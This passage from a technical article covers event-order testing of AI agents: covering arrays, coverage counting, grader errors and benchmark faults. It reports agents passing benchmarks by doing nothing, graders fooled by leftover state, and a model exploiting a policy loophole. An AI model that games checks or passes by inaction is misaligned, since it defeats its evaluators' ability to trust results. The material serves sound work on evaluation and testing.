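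Any design that puts each event last in some test needs at least *n* tests in total. The number of tests needed to cover positions therefore grows in proportion to the number of events, while the number needed to cover relative orders grows only logarithmically. If only a few events seem likely to matter in last place, a tester can add one test for each of them instead.

Some position effects are much easier to find. One of the memory programs described earlier keeps only the last three records to arrive, so it loses any record followed by three or more others. With seven or more records, testing it on any order and the reverse of that order makes it lose each record at least once.

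Rotated orders keep almost all the same events next to each other, so they can miss failures that need two particular events to be adjacent. Ratliff found one such failure in an Android lock screen called Super Locker, where opening the emergency call screen and then immediately pressing the camera button let an attacker get past the lock. An array of strength 4 happened to put these events together, but, as with last place, no strength below *n* guarantees this, because a left-over event can always go between the two.

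For an even number of events, *n* tests can cover every position and every adjacent pair. For the refund, these six are enough:

| Test | Order in which the events reach the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | identity, payment, approval, stock, notice, address |
| 2 | payment, stock, identity, address, approval, notice |
| 3 | stock, address, payment, notice, identity, approval |
| 4 | address, notice, stock, approval, payment, identity |
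| 5 | notice, approval, address, identity, stock, payment |
| 6 | approval, identity, notice, payment, address, stock |

Each event appears once in each position and once immediately after each of the other five. If the agent fails only in test 3, the cause could be that the approval came last or that the stock record came first, since both happened only in that test. Another test that ends with the approval but starts with a different event would help distinguish these explanations.

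## Prerequisites, repeated events and orders the agent chooses itself

The third premise, that the tester can impose every order in the array, doesn't always hold, because some events must wait for others, some happen more than once, and an agent decides when to call its tools. Prerequisites already caused problems in the military system that led Kuhn and colleagues to develop the method.

### Eight steps on a laptop

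The system connected a laptop to five peripheral devices. Kuhn and colleagues could not describe it in detail because of confidentiality rules. The test procedure had eight steps: boot the laptop, open an application, run a scan, and connect each of the five peripherals. The testers knew from experience that some peripherals could fail if a partner device was missing at start-up, so the order of the connections mattered.

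Eight steps have 40,320 orders, but the application can't open before the laptop boots, and the scan can't run before the application opens. Only one order in six has those three steps in the right sequence, which leaves 6,720. The testers also treated some orders as duplicates, because the order in which devices are plugged in before the boot makes no difference. They put the number of valid, distinct orders at around 7,000, although merging all the duplicates would reduce it to 5,056. Either number is far too many when a person has to plug in the devices by hand.

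The testers set the boot step aside and generated a 12-test array of strength 3 for the other seven steps. The algorithm adds the reverse of every test, so the scan had to come before the application opened in exactly six of the 12 tests.

The testers could easily repair two of the six tests by swapping the scan and the application, which were next to each other. One of the other four ran the scan first and opened the application fifth, so swapping them would have lost some valid orders, such as running the scan, connecting P-3 and then connecting P-5. The testers replaced this test with four valid ones that put the scan and the application in different places among the peripherals. They replaced each of the remaining three with two tests.

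They then put the boot at the start of all 18 tests and added a 19th with the peripherals connected before the boot. The first 18 contain all 195 valid 3-way orders of the other seven steps.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that a two-test array of strength 2 would have missed the errors mentioned earlier, which didn't depend only on the order of two events. The array might have caught some by chance, since its two tests contain a third of all 3-way orders. Kuhn and colleagues don't say how many errors there were or which orders triggered them, so the case study is weak evidence about how often strength 3 is needed.

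### Covering only the possible orders

Precedence constraints fix the order of some pairs of events and leave other pairs free. These constraints define a partial order, and a complete ordering that respects all of them is called a linear extension. Each test must be a linear extension, and the tests only have to cover the *t*-way orders that the constraints allow.

Suppose the refund shop changes its software so that it requests the payment record only after the identity check has returned, and asks the manager for approval only after the stock record shows that the grinder is back. Each constraint halves the number of complete orders, so 180 of the 720 remain. 96 of the 120 three-way orders are still possible.

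Only tests 1, 6 and 9 of NIST's ten-test array satisfy both constraints. If the tester deleted the other seven, the remaining three would cover 48 of the 96 possible orders. In all three, the address change comes before the approval, so even an agent that accepts any approval in its history would pass.

A better approach is to treat the identity check and the payment record as one block, and the stock record and the approval as another. The tester then has four things to arrange, and the six-test array for four events gives tests 1 to 6 below. These cover every possible 3-way order except those in which another event falls between the two events in a block, which tests 7 and 8 cover.

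| Test | Order in which the events reach the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | identity, payment, notice, stock, approval, address |
| 2 | stock, approval, identity, payment, address, notice |
| 3 | stock, approval, notice, address, identity, payment |
| 4 | address, identity, payment, stock, approval, notice |
| 5 | address, notice, stock, approval, identity, payment |
| 6 | notice, identity, payment, address, stock, approval |
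| 7 | identity, stock, address, notice, approval, payment |
| 8 | stock, identity, payment, approval, address, notice |

The approval, address change and notice occur in that order in tests 2 and 8, so the agent that never goes back to an amended cheque fails both. Test 8 also catches the more careful agent, whose failure needs four events in order. Coverage at strength 3 doesn't require this, because the address change and the notice could go anywhere in test 8 without affecting that coverage.

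Eight tests are also the minimum for six events without constraints. The two constraints removed a fifth of the 3-way orders, but this construction still uses eight tests. A solver could check whether seven would be enough.

### When two tests no longer cover every pair

The reverse of a valid test breaks every constraint, so a tester can't cover all pairs by running one order forwards and backwards. In the refund example, two tests are still enough if the tester reverses the order of the blocks but not the events inside them:

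- identity, payment, stock, approval, address, notice
- notice, address, stock, approval, identity, payment

The smallest number of valid tests needed to cover every possible 2-way order is the dimension of the partial order. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* shows that two tests are enough when the constraints form a tree, with each event directly triggered by at most one other. The tester follows each branch to its end before starting the next, taking them from left to right in one test and from right to left in the other. Some agent runs have this shape, for example when an agent starts several subagents and each makes its own tool calls.

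The dimension can be much larger if events have several prerequisites. Suppose five managers each file a report and sign a release, and nobody can sign until the other four have filed. A manager may sign before filing her own report, and the tester wants to cover this case for each manager. No single test can cover it for two of them. If Ann signs before filing, Bob must have filed already, and he can't sign until she files, so he signs after filing. Five managers therefore need five tests, and 50 managers need 50, just to cover pairs.

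Computing the dimension is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every partial order. Even approximating it is hard.

Long procedures need many tests at strength 3. Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps in a fixed sequence, and the customer can cancel at any point. There are 21 possible orders, one for each place where the cancellation can go. Two tests cover all the pairs, one with the cancellation first and one with it last. But strength 3 requires all 21 tests, because an order such as "step 7, cancellation, step 8" occurs in only one of them. If the 21 events could happen in any order, 12 tests would cover every 3-way order.

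More generally, if some event can interrupt a chain of *m* steps at any point, an array of strength 3 or higher needs at least *m* + 1 tests. The logarithmic growth described earlier therefore doesn't extend to long procedures. Balanced trees have short chains, and *Hitting Families* gives a strength-3 construction for them whose size still grows with the logarithm of the number of events.

### Letting a solver build the array

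Repairing an array by hand is slow and tends to add tests. Brain, Erdem and colleagues instead applied answer set programming, the solver-based approach described earlier, to the laptop problem in *Event-Sequence Testing using Answer-Set Programming*. Seven short rules define an ordinary array, and a few more lines exclude the impossible orders.

| Requirement for the eight laptop steps | Tests |
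|---|---|
| Every 3-way order, ignoring prerequisites | 8 |
| Every possible 3-way order, in valid tests only | 9 |
| The same, but strength 2 between the boot and the peripherals | 8 |
| Kuhn and colleagues' array, repaired by hand | 19 |

The solver can also prove that an array is as small as possible by showing that no smaller one exists. It found the nine-test array in a fraction of a second and took about a minute to rule out eight. Brain and colleagues then added requirements about which USB port each device used, without needing more tests. They searched the eight-test arrays for one that covered as many 4-way orders as possible, and stopped after 15 minutes without an improvement.

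Part of the reduction from 19 tests to eight comes from a looser requirement. In the published array, only one test connects P-3, then P-2, then P-4, and it connects all three before the boot. The testers assumed that the order of connections before the boot makes no difference. The hand-repaired array includes the same order after the boot, when it could matter. A tester who uses a solver should therefore check that each order occurs where it could have an effect.

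Solvers also have difficulty with larger problems. Brain and colleagues proved that the general problem, with any list of permitted tests and any list of orders to cover, is NP-complete. Their solver quickly reached its limit at strength 4, but it could handle 40 events when it chose one test at a time instead of the whole array. NIST's greedy program has to turn off its reversal step when the tester forbids an order.

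Other generators can handle ordering rules more complicated than "this before that". Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) start from a labelled transition system, a map of the system's states and the events that lead from one state to another. Kacker and Kuhn (2019) describe a notation for sequencing rules in *An Approach to T-way Test Sequence Generation With Constraints*. They found the notation intuitive, but generating the tests took significant time.

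Linear extensions can also make an existing array smaller. In a method that Colbourn describes, a program goes through the tests and notes which *t*-way orders each one is the first to cover. It deletes any test that is not the first to cover any, and replaces each remaining test with any other ordering that keeps the *t*-way orders noted for it. Repeating this many times reduced a strength-4 array for six events from 34 tests to 24, the minimum. The same method should work with prerequisites, since the program can add them to the orders that each test has to keep.

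### Events that happen more than once

A sequence covering array includes each event exactly once, but a customer may change her address twice, and a tool may return the same result several times. If there are few repeats, the tester can treat each one as a separate event. Two changes to different addresses can then come in either order. Two identical messages need a constraint that the first copy precedes the second, because swapping them changes nothing.

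If any event can recur at any time, the tester can list *k* types of event and aim to cover all *k*ᵗ possible runs of *t* consecutive events. The refund has six types, so for *t* = 3 there are 6³ = 216 runs, including ones such as "address, address, approval".

A de Bruijn sequence is the shortest circular sequence that contains all of these runs, and each run occurs in it once. Written as a line, it has *k*ᵗ + *t* − 1 events, or 218 for the refund. No real customer conversation would look like this, and by the end the agent would be reading a very long history. If the tester uses separate conversations of ten events instead, each one contains eight runs of three, so the tester needs at least 27 conversations.

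If an order counts as covered even when other events come in between, a single conversation that goes through the six refund events three times covers every 3-way order, because each event can be taken from a different round. This conversation contains the order approval, address, notice, but it can still miss the failure. If each round follows the order of the original table, the agent reads the notice before the first approval. It has already read the rule by then, so the failure doesn't occur.

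*Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* includes a stricter definition that avoids this problem. A test covers an order of chosen events only if none of those events occurs anywhere else in the test. By this definition, the 18-event conversation covers nothing. The tester can also write other criteria, such as "an approval arrives between two address changes", or treat some orders as equivalent. In noughts and crosses, for instance, there are 255,168 ways to play a game, but only 26,830 if rotated and mirrored boards count as the same. A refund tester could merge orders that differ only in whether the payment record or the stock record comes first, although the agent may handle those orders differently.

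### When the content of events matters too

Two address changes may affect an agent differently if one address is abroad. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker's *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* extends coverage to the order in which combinations of input values occur across successive tests.

In one example, a file system error appears only if one test fills the file by writing from the start and a later test writes from the last position. Six tests cover every pair of values for four yes-or-no inputs, but in their original order the write from the last position comes too early, so the error stays hidden until two of the tests are swapped.

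There are 24 ways to choose two of the four inputs and give them values, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 ordered pairs of such combinations. Running the six tests twice in a row covers all 576, because any combination in the first round precedes every combination in the second. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker prove more generally that a series of tests covers every sequence of *s* combinations exactly when it can be divided into *s* successive parts that each cover all the combinations.

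This result suits agents that carry out several tasks without a reset. A shop could write a small set of refund tasks that covers every pair of relevant settings, such as a large amount and an expired card, and run the set twice in one session.

Sometimes one combination has to come immediately after another. A de Bruijn sequence of the six tests covers every such pair in 6² + 1 = 37 tests. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. One of its faults appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake, switched to electrons and started the beam within about eight seconds. A tester who made the two selections in order but worked slowly would have missed this fault, so the tests also had to vary the delay. The researchers acknowledge that they knew about the flaw when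 they designed the example.

### Orders the agent decides

A tester can control when tool results, user messages and changes in the environment reach the agent. For example, the tester can replace the real tools with mocks that return prepared results at chosen moments, or replay recorded results. But a tool normally returns a result only after the agent has called it.

If an agent requests the stock record only after reading the payment record, the harness can't deliver the stock record first. The agent has in effect added a precedence constraint, and it may add a different one in the next run. The tester could have the harness start all the lookups itself, but that test is fair only if the deployed harness does the same.

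The agent can also skip a call or finish early. A refund test covers 20 3-way orders, but only ten if one event is missing and four if the agent closes the case after four events. If the agent never looks up the stock in any run, the tests still cover all 60 3-way orders of the other five events, because removing the stock record from every test doesn't change their relative order.

The missing orders are unlikely to be random. An agent that closes the case as soon as the manager approves will often miss an address change that comes after the approval, which is the order the tester most needs to see. Discarding incomplete runs and reporting the pass rate of the rest would therefore be misleading.

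Recounting the coverage from the trajectories avoids this. For each run, the tester lists the events in the order in which they first entered the model's input, which may differ from the order in which the tools finished. *Generalized Coverage Criteria* defines the coverage ratio as:

coverage = (criteria that at least one test meets) / (criteria that at least one possible sequence meets)

The coverage score leaves out impossible orders. In the refund example with two constraints, the three valid tests from NIST's array cover 48 of the 96 possible 3-way orders, or 50%. Dividing by all 120 3-way orders would give 40%, and even tests that covered every possible order would reach only 80%. A possible order should stay in the denominator even if the agent has never produced it, since another run might.

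Repeated calls also need a counting rule. If the agent looks up the payment before and after the address change, the trajectory contains both orders of the two events. Counting both would overstate coverage, because the agent had already read the payment record before the address change.

The greedy algorithm is easy to adapt to these cases. After each run, the tester marks as covered only the orders that occurred, then chooses the next test to cover as many of the remaining ones as possible. Brain and colleagues proposed something similar as future work, with a solver choosing new orders while the tests are running. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker also describe a tool, Corder, that measures how many orders of input combinations an existing set of tests covers and lists the missing ones.

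### What coverage measures for agents count

Testers already commonly use recorded trajectories to measure agent tests. *AgentAssay* calculates coverage from them without running the agent again, so it needs no additional model calls. It measures coverage of tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models. The trajectories list every step in sequence, so a tester could also calculate the coverage of *t*-way orders from the same data.

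In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list possible sequences of tool calls. For each environment, the model proposes workflows of different lengths and describes how each could go wrong, for example because the agent uses an account number that has since changed. It then writes concrete user requests for each workflow. In the main experiments, this produced 25 types of workflow with 20 test cases each.

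To find gaps in an existing benchmark, the researchers turned its unsafe cases into a short list of safety rules and gave these to the agent. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new test cases still led to unsafe behaviour.

This is good evidence that the benchmarks miss some kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure order coverage. The percentage depends on which cases the model wrote, and another language model judged whether each run was safe. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. A sequence covering array covers a much narrower set of tests, but within that set the tester can count exactly what is missing.

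Tests of the harness often miss much of its code as well. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined how well developers' own tests for ten widely used agents covered the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs it. On average, the tests ran 44% of this code's lines and 41% of its branches, although the share of lines varied from 5% to 93% between agents. When the researchers generated additional tests, they found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown.

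A tester should look at line coverage first, because tests can't find order-dependent failures in code they never run. But like tool coverage, line coverage doesn't show which orders the tests included.

### Several agents writing to the same state

When several agents share files or database rows, the order of their reads and writes matters too. Suppose two agents each read a record and then write a new version. Their four operations can happen in six orders. In four of these, both agents read before either writes, so the second write replaces the first without taking it into account.

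An array of strength 2 can miss this failure. If agent 1 finishes before agent 2 starts in one test, and agent 2 finishes before agent 1 starts in another, the two tests cover every possible ordered pair of events, but the failure occurs in neither. An array of strength 3 exposes it because at least one test has agent 1 read, then agent 2 read, then agent 1 write.

Only 24 of the 2,520 ways to interleave four agents' operations avoid the problem. It is therefore unsurprising that *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports lost writes in all 20 trials where four agents wrote to the same place at once and the last write won. A tester is unlikely to need a designed set of orders to find a failure this common.

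Stale reads are easier to miss. In one of Khan's examples, four agents work on a software bug and share a description of the database. Two of them read that the project uses PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite, and the first two finish their work for the wrong database. Each agent writes to its own file, so no agent overwrites another's work and no error appears.

Khan's system prevents this by logging what each agent reads and rejecting its write if any of that information has since changed. The agent must then reread it and try again. In one experiment on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on an inconsistent view of the shared state without this check, and none of 638 did with it.

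The check can miss some of the information an agent relies on, because a model may use information it read many steps earlier. In one set of runs, the reads logged during a step accounted for only 26.1% of the shared information that the agent referred to in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the references that agents reported, but agents also reported using information they hadn't used.

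Preventing lost writes doesn't guarantee a coherent result either. When Khan had several agents write to one shared text, the final version contradicted itself in every run with the check against lost writes and in 85.6% of runs without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed.

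## Recognising a failure: final states, graders and leftover state in benchmarks

The fourth premise is that the tester can recognise a failure. Checking this requires a task with a correct answer, which the tree-planting decisions didn't have. In the refund task, the agent should release the cheque in five of the ten tests. In the other five, it should hold the cheque and ask the manager again.

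### Four oracles for the refund

The least demanding oracle compares the final states of runs that use different event orders. If they all match, the agent passes, and the tester doesn't have to work out the correct state. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Chen (2026) describes it in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* as checking relations between related inputs when no direct oracle is available.

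Comparing final states is only fair for events that commute, meaning that swapping them shouldn't change the outcome. The payment record and the stock record commute, but the approval and the address change don't. The tester therefore has to split the ten tests into two groups, by whether the approval or the address change came first, and compare final states only within each group. The comparison should also skip fields such as timestamps, which can differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

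Another oracle is a rule that every trajectory must satisfy, such as "no refund before the identity check". Rules can check intermediate steps as well as the final state, but they detect only the failures that somebody thought to write a rule for.

A tester can also compare each run with a reference run, a sequence of actions known to be correct. *τ-bench* compares the final states of the two runs.

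The table shows the results of applying these oracles to the careful agent, the careless agent and the agent that never goes back to a cheque it has amended.

| Oracle | Careful agent | Careless agent | Agent that never goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same final state in all ten tests | fails | passes | fails |
| Same final state within each group of five | passes | passes | fails |
| No refund before the identity check | passes | passes | passes |
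| No cheque if the address has changed since the last approval | passes | fails 5 tests | fails 2 tests |
| Same final state as one reference run, from test 1 | fails 5 tests | passes | fails 3 tests |
| Same final state as a separate reference run for each group | passes | fails 5 tests | fails 2 tests |

Only the rule about the address and the pair of reference runs grade all three agents correctly. Comparing final states within groups misses the careless agent because that agent makes the same mistake in all five tests of one group. The identity rule passes all three agents because cheques leave at five o'clock, after all six events. The single reference run grades the last agent backwards, failing it in the three tests where it correctly held the cheque and passing it in the two where it sent money to an unapproved address.

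Separate reference runs work here because the tester chose the order of events and knows which final state to expect. For a recorded run from the live shop, the grader would first have to determine that order from the trajectory.

Comparing an agent's result with a reference run can also reject good solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* because it found a policy loophole that gave the user a better result. A more flexible check lists what must change and what must stay the same, as in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026). In one of its tasks, the agent must mark five unread invoice emails as read. It can do this in any way, but it fails if it changes another message. For the refund, the list might require one cheque for $180 and forbid changes to anyone else's orders.

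The remaining option is to have another language model read the trajectory and judge it. A judge can assess things that are hard to program, such as whether the agent explained the delay clearly. Judging the order of events is harder, because the judge reads the same messages in the same sequence as the agent did, and "Approved" has the same wording in all ten tests. Whatever misled the agent may therefore mislead the judge too. A narrow question, such as "Which address was on the request when the manager approved it?", is probably safer than a broad one because a program can check the answer.

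Testers often combine several graders. Anthropic's example for a refund agent requires a resolved ticket, a processed refund, an identity check and a confirmation, and also uses a model to judge the agent's tone. The example specifies the required tool calls but not their order, so the careless agent could pass checks like these.

### Failures that the final state doesn't show

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a final-state check misses. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's card and reports success. Afterwards the database looks the same as if Bob had bought the bag himself. The rule that customers can change only their own reservations is not in the agent's instructions or its tool descriptions, so an ordinary test would catch the error only if somebody had thought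 of the rule beforehand.

AgenTest uses language models to look for such rules and test them:

1. It extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and infers others from general knowledge of the business.
2. It splits each rule into cases with a starting condition, a request and the behaviour to expect. A rule that allows cancellation for any of four reasons becomes six cases, one for each reason and two in which the agent must refuse.
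3. It finds or creates database records that meet the condition, and briefs a simulated customer.
4. It varies how the customer presents the request, and runs the conversation.
5. It checks the messages, tool calls and state changes against conditions fixed before the run. Programs check arguments, states and the order of events. A model judges the rest and must support its verdict with quotations, which a program looks up in the trajectory.

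This produced 551 cases for the airline, retail and telecom agents of *τ²-Bench*. The researchers could set up 504 of them and ran each three times, once with a cooperative customer and twice with variations. Agents committed violations in 89 cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. The benchmark's own tasks exposed 5 and 8, respectively. Two of the researchers reviewed every AgenTest run by hand, so these counts don't depend on the automatic verdicts.

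In 60% of the DeepSeek runs with a violation, and 59% of the Qwen runs with one, the final state alone couldn't reveal it. The database was unchanged in 42% of these DeepSeek runs and 37% of these Qwen runs. In the other 18% and 22%, the agent did change it, but to a state that a run within the rules could also have produced, as it did with Bob's bag. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (2026) overstates this result by describing about 60% of the bugs as leaving a "completely clean" final database. The percentages also count runs rather than bugs, and several runs can expose the same bug.

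The careless refund agent's runs are among those that did change the database. In test 5 it leaves a released cheque, the new address and an approval on file. It leaves the same records in test 1, where releasing the cheque is correct. The shop could make the difference visible by storing the address that each approval covered.

Some of AgenTest's variations change the order of events. In one, the customer agrees to a change before the agent has listed the details. In another, the customer continues with her request after the agent has transferred her to a human. The DeepSeek agents had 6 violation cases in 504 runs with cooperative customers, compared with 89 in all 1,512 runs. This difference doesn't measure sensitivity to order, because the variations also change wording, values and framing. The 12 DeepSeek cases and 25 Qwen cases in which the agent acted before a required confirmation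 or check are more directly relevant.

A rule can be wrong. The reviewers rejected 12% of the 551 cases, including one whose rule forbade post-office-box addresses even though nothing in the agent's instructions or tools did. They confirmed 161 (83%) of the 195 violations that the automatic oracle reported on DeepSeek. A tester who lets a model write the rules should read them before relying on the verdicts.

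AgenTest also missed some violations of rules it had tested. Most of these violations appeared in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and then asking for compensation. Testing each rule separately can't expose failures that come from such combinations.

### How often graders are wrong

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs.

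| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, retail | Final database and checks on the conversation | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the claims in the answer | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

Programs and models both made grading mistakes. In one *τ²-Bench* task, a user cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred her to a human without returning anything, and the grader passed it because the expected result was an unchanged database.

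Across 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same setup, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread comes from the agent, but the grader also generates new criteria each time it grades a task, so two runs with identical actions can get different verdicts. In a test that varies the order of events, this could easily be mistaken for sensitivity to order. Grading the same trajectory several times would show how much of the difference comes from the grader.

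For a sequence covering array, a false pass does more damage than a false failure. The tester loses some time reading the trajectory after a false failure, but a false pass in test 7 can hide a failure that no other test would trigger. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on *τ²-Bench*, eight were false failures and three were false passes.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, avoids false passes by having programs check the facts first. A model then judges only what remains, such as the quality of an explanation, and can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the benchmark's 420 verdicts, and the other 19 were false failures. The tasks differ from those in the other benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive. The same arrangement would suit the refund, where a program can check the address and the approval, and a model can assess the agent's message to the customer.

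### Doing nothing, and other ways to pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from known faults. One part covers task design: whether an agent can solve each task if, and only if, it has the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Another covers grading: whether a pass means that the agent solved the task. They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found task-design flaws in seven, grading flaws in seven, and shortcomings in how results were reported in all ten.

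In *τ-bench*, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, for example a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. That agent scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, 38% to 35%. An order test for the refund could have the same fault, because in five of the ten tests no cheque should go out, and a crashed agent won't send one. The oracle should also require a new request to the manager.

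WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of real websites, had loose text matching and a model judge that accepted empty answers. Together these flaws raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In OSWorld, which tests agents on a whole computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke because they used live websites that had changed. The graders checked for page elements that no longer existed, which lowered one agent's score on these tasks by 28 points.

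Developers have repaired some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to fix CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which removed an overestimate of 33 points. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, replaced the loose text matching and added checks on the data stored by each site. Its software, from ServiceNow, can also grade recorded network traffic, so testers can regrade old runs without the websites. It has been harder to stop benchmarks from giving agents credit for doing nothing, as the two unreturned orders in *τ²-Bench* show.

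### State that a benchmark leaves behind

The checklist requires a benchmark to clear all leftover data before each task. KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, neither protects its database from changes nor restores it between runs, so one agent's edit can change the next agent's answer.

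*τ-bench* passes this item because it reloads its database before every run, but Chen found a leftover-state fault within a single run. To grade an agent, *τ-bench* computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's final database. It then resets the database, carries out the reference actions and compares the new hash with the agent's, but it never restores the agent's database.

Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution. This second grading compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye would have passed the database check. The first verdict isn't affected.

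Across 4,320 runs, the success rate was 94.3% under the faulty grading and 65.5% after correction. The error varied by agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place with 98.0% to third with 64.4%, while Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first. The leader was not clearly ahead of the runner-up in either ranking, but Qwen3.7-Plus was clearly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after the correction.

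The grading step also adds the reference actions to the environment's log of what the agent did. Chen cites an audit of a public archive that found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the log contained a complete reference solution although the agent had called no tools. Anyone who recalculates order coverage from these logs would count steps the agent never took.

When Chen wrote in October 2026, a proposed fix for *τ-bench* restored the data but not the log, and was off by default. *τ²-Bench* avoids the problem by grading in newly created environments.

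The documentation of other benchmarks doesn't always show whether their resets are complete. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reports that some benchmarks document a full reset, while others describe set-up and clean-up steps without fully specifying what these cover.

Researchers also choose how often to reset the test environment. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) runs three rounds of the same 108 WebArena tasks and restores the websites between rounds, because many tasks change a site. Within a round, later tasks still run on sites with any changes that earlier tasks made. Every method gets the tasks in the same order, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show whether another order would have changed the scores.

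A score that changes with task order doesn't prove that the environment is at fault. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tests agents that keep a memory from one task to the next. On WebArena, the agents' scores fell significantly when the researchers shuffled the tasks. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, so the agents may learn more when they start with easy tasks.

### How one software test spoils the next

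Ordinary software tests interfere with each other in the same way, and testers have worked out orders that expose the interference. The victims described earlier fail when they run after a polluter, a test that changes state they share. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) adds the cleaner, a test that happens to undo the polluter's change.

Its example comes from a library for sending web requests. One test changes a shared setting that controls how the library opens connections, and doesn't change it back. A second test, nullConnectionFactory, resets the setting. A third, postWithNumericQueryParams, needs the setting to have its original value, so it fails if it runs after the first test and nullConnectionFactory hasn't run in between.

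Suppose a suite contains these three tests and an unrelated one. The order polluter, cleaner, victim, unrelated and its reverse form an array of strength 2. The victim passes both times, because the cleaner comes between the other two in the first order and the victim runs before the polluter in the second. These four orders do find the fault:

| Order | Victim |
|---|---|
| polluter, cleaner, unrelated, victim | passes |
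| cleaner, victim, polluter, unrelated | passes |
| victim, unrelated, cleaner, polluter | passes |
| unrelated, polluter, victim, cleaner | fails |

This is a Tuscan square because each test comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) uses such squares to generate orders for software tests, and the six refund tests that covered every adjacent pair have the same property. A suite of *n* tests has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and each order puts *n* − 1 of them side by side, so covering them all takes at least *n* orders.

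An array of strength 3 would also find this fault, since it must contain the order polluter, victim, cleaner. If the suite has two cleaners, strength 3 no longer guarantees finding the fault, because every test that runs the polluter before the victim may run one of the cleaners between them. With *m* cleaners, the guarantee requires strength *m* + 2. A Tuscan square works with any number of cleaners, but it can miss a victim that fails only after two polluters have run, which strength 3 would catch if there were no cleaners.

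A brittle test, which needs another test to prepare its state, is easier to find. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* gives an example in which one test displays text on a page and the next checks the page without displaying anything. If only one test can prepare that state, running the tests in any order and then in reverse will expose the problem.

Covering every adjacent pair of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* would take 50 orders of 50 tasks each, or 2,500 task runs, which is expensive with agents. *Reduction of Test Re-runs* reduces the number of re-runs for ordinary software by prioritising tests that use the same shared variable. A benchmark tester could similarly prioritise tasks that touch the same tables or files.

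To check only the reset, a tester can run each task's reference solution from a script in all 50 orders, without calling a model. If a solution passes alone but fails after another task, the reset is incomplete.

### Replaying a run without the model

Chen used a similar method to correct the 4,320 verdicts. A program reran every recorded tool call against a clean database, with no model involved, and compared the final database with the reference. It took the calls from the agent's message history because the environment's log might also contain reference actions. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character.

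The same method can help find why an agent failed an order test. The tester starts from a fresh copy of the environment, repeats the recorded calls, and delivers each outside event between the same two calls as before.

| What happens on replay | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The tool results differ from the recorded ones | The environment, for example leftover state or a dependence on the clock |
| The tool results match, but the verdict changes | The grader, or something that changed the state after the agent finished |
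| The tool results and the verdict both match | The agent's actions, or a mistake in the oracle |

Suppose the agent refuses the refund in test 6 because the payment record shows that the shop has already refunded the grinder. If the record shows no refund on replay, an earlier test probably left that refund in the record, and the agent responded sensibly to what it read. If the agent sends the cheque to an unapproved address in test 5 and the replay is identical, leftover state is an unlikely explanation.

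After an agent fails, the tester can check the oracle by running a script of the correct actions with events in the same order. If the script also fails, at least part of the problem lies outside the agent.

A replay can't separate the model from the harness, because the two produced the recorded calls together. If the harness dropped the policy notice, the replay would still match perfectly. The tester has to look at the exact prompt the model received before each call.

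Replays can also differ for harmless reasons. Chen mentions reports from *τ²-Bench* of tools whose results depend on the time and tools that save a change before reporting an error. Matching results don't fully prove that two databases are identical, because the databases can differ in places the agent didn't query.

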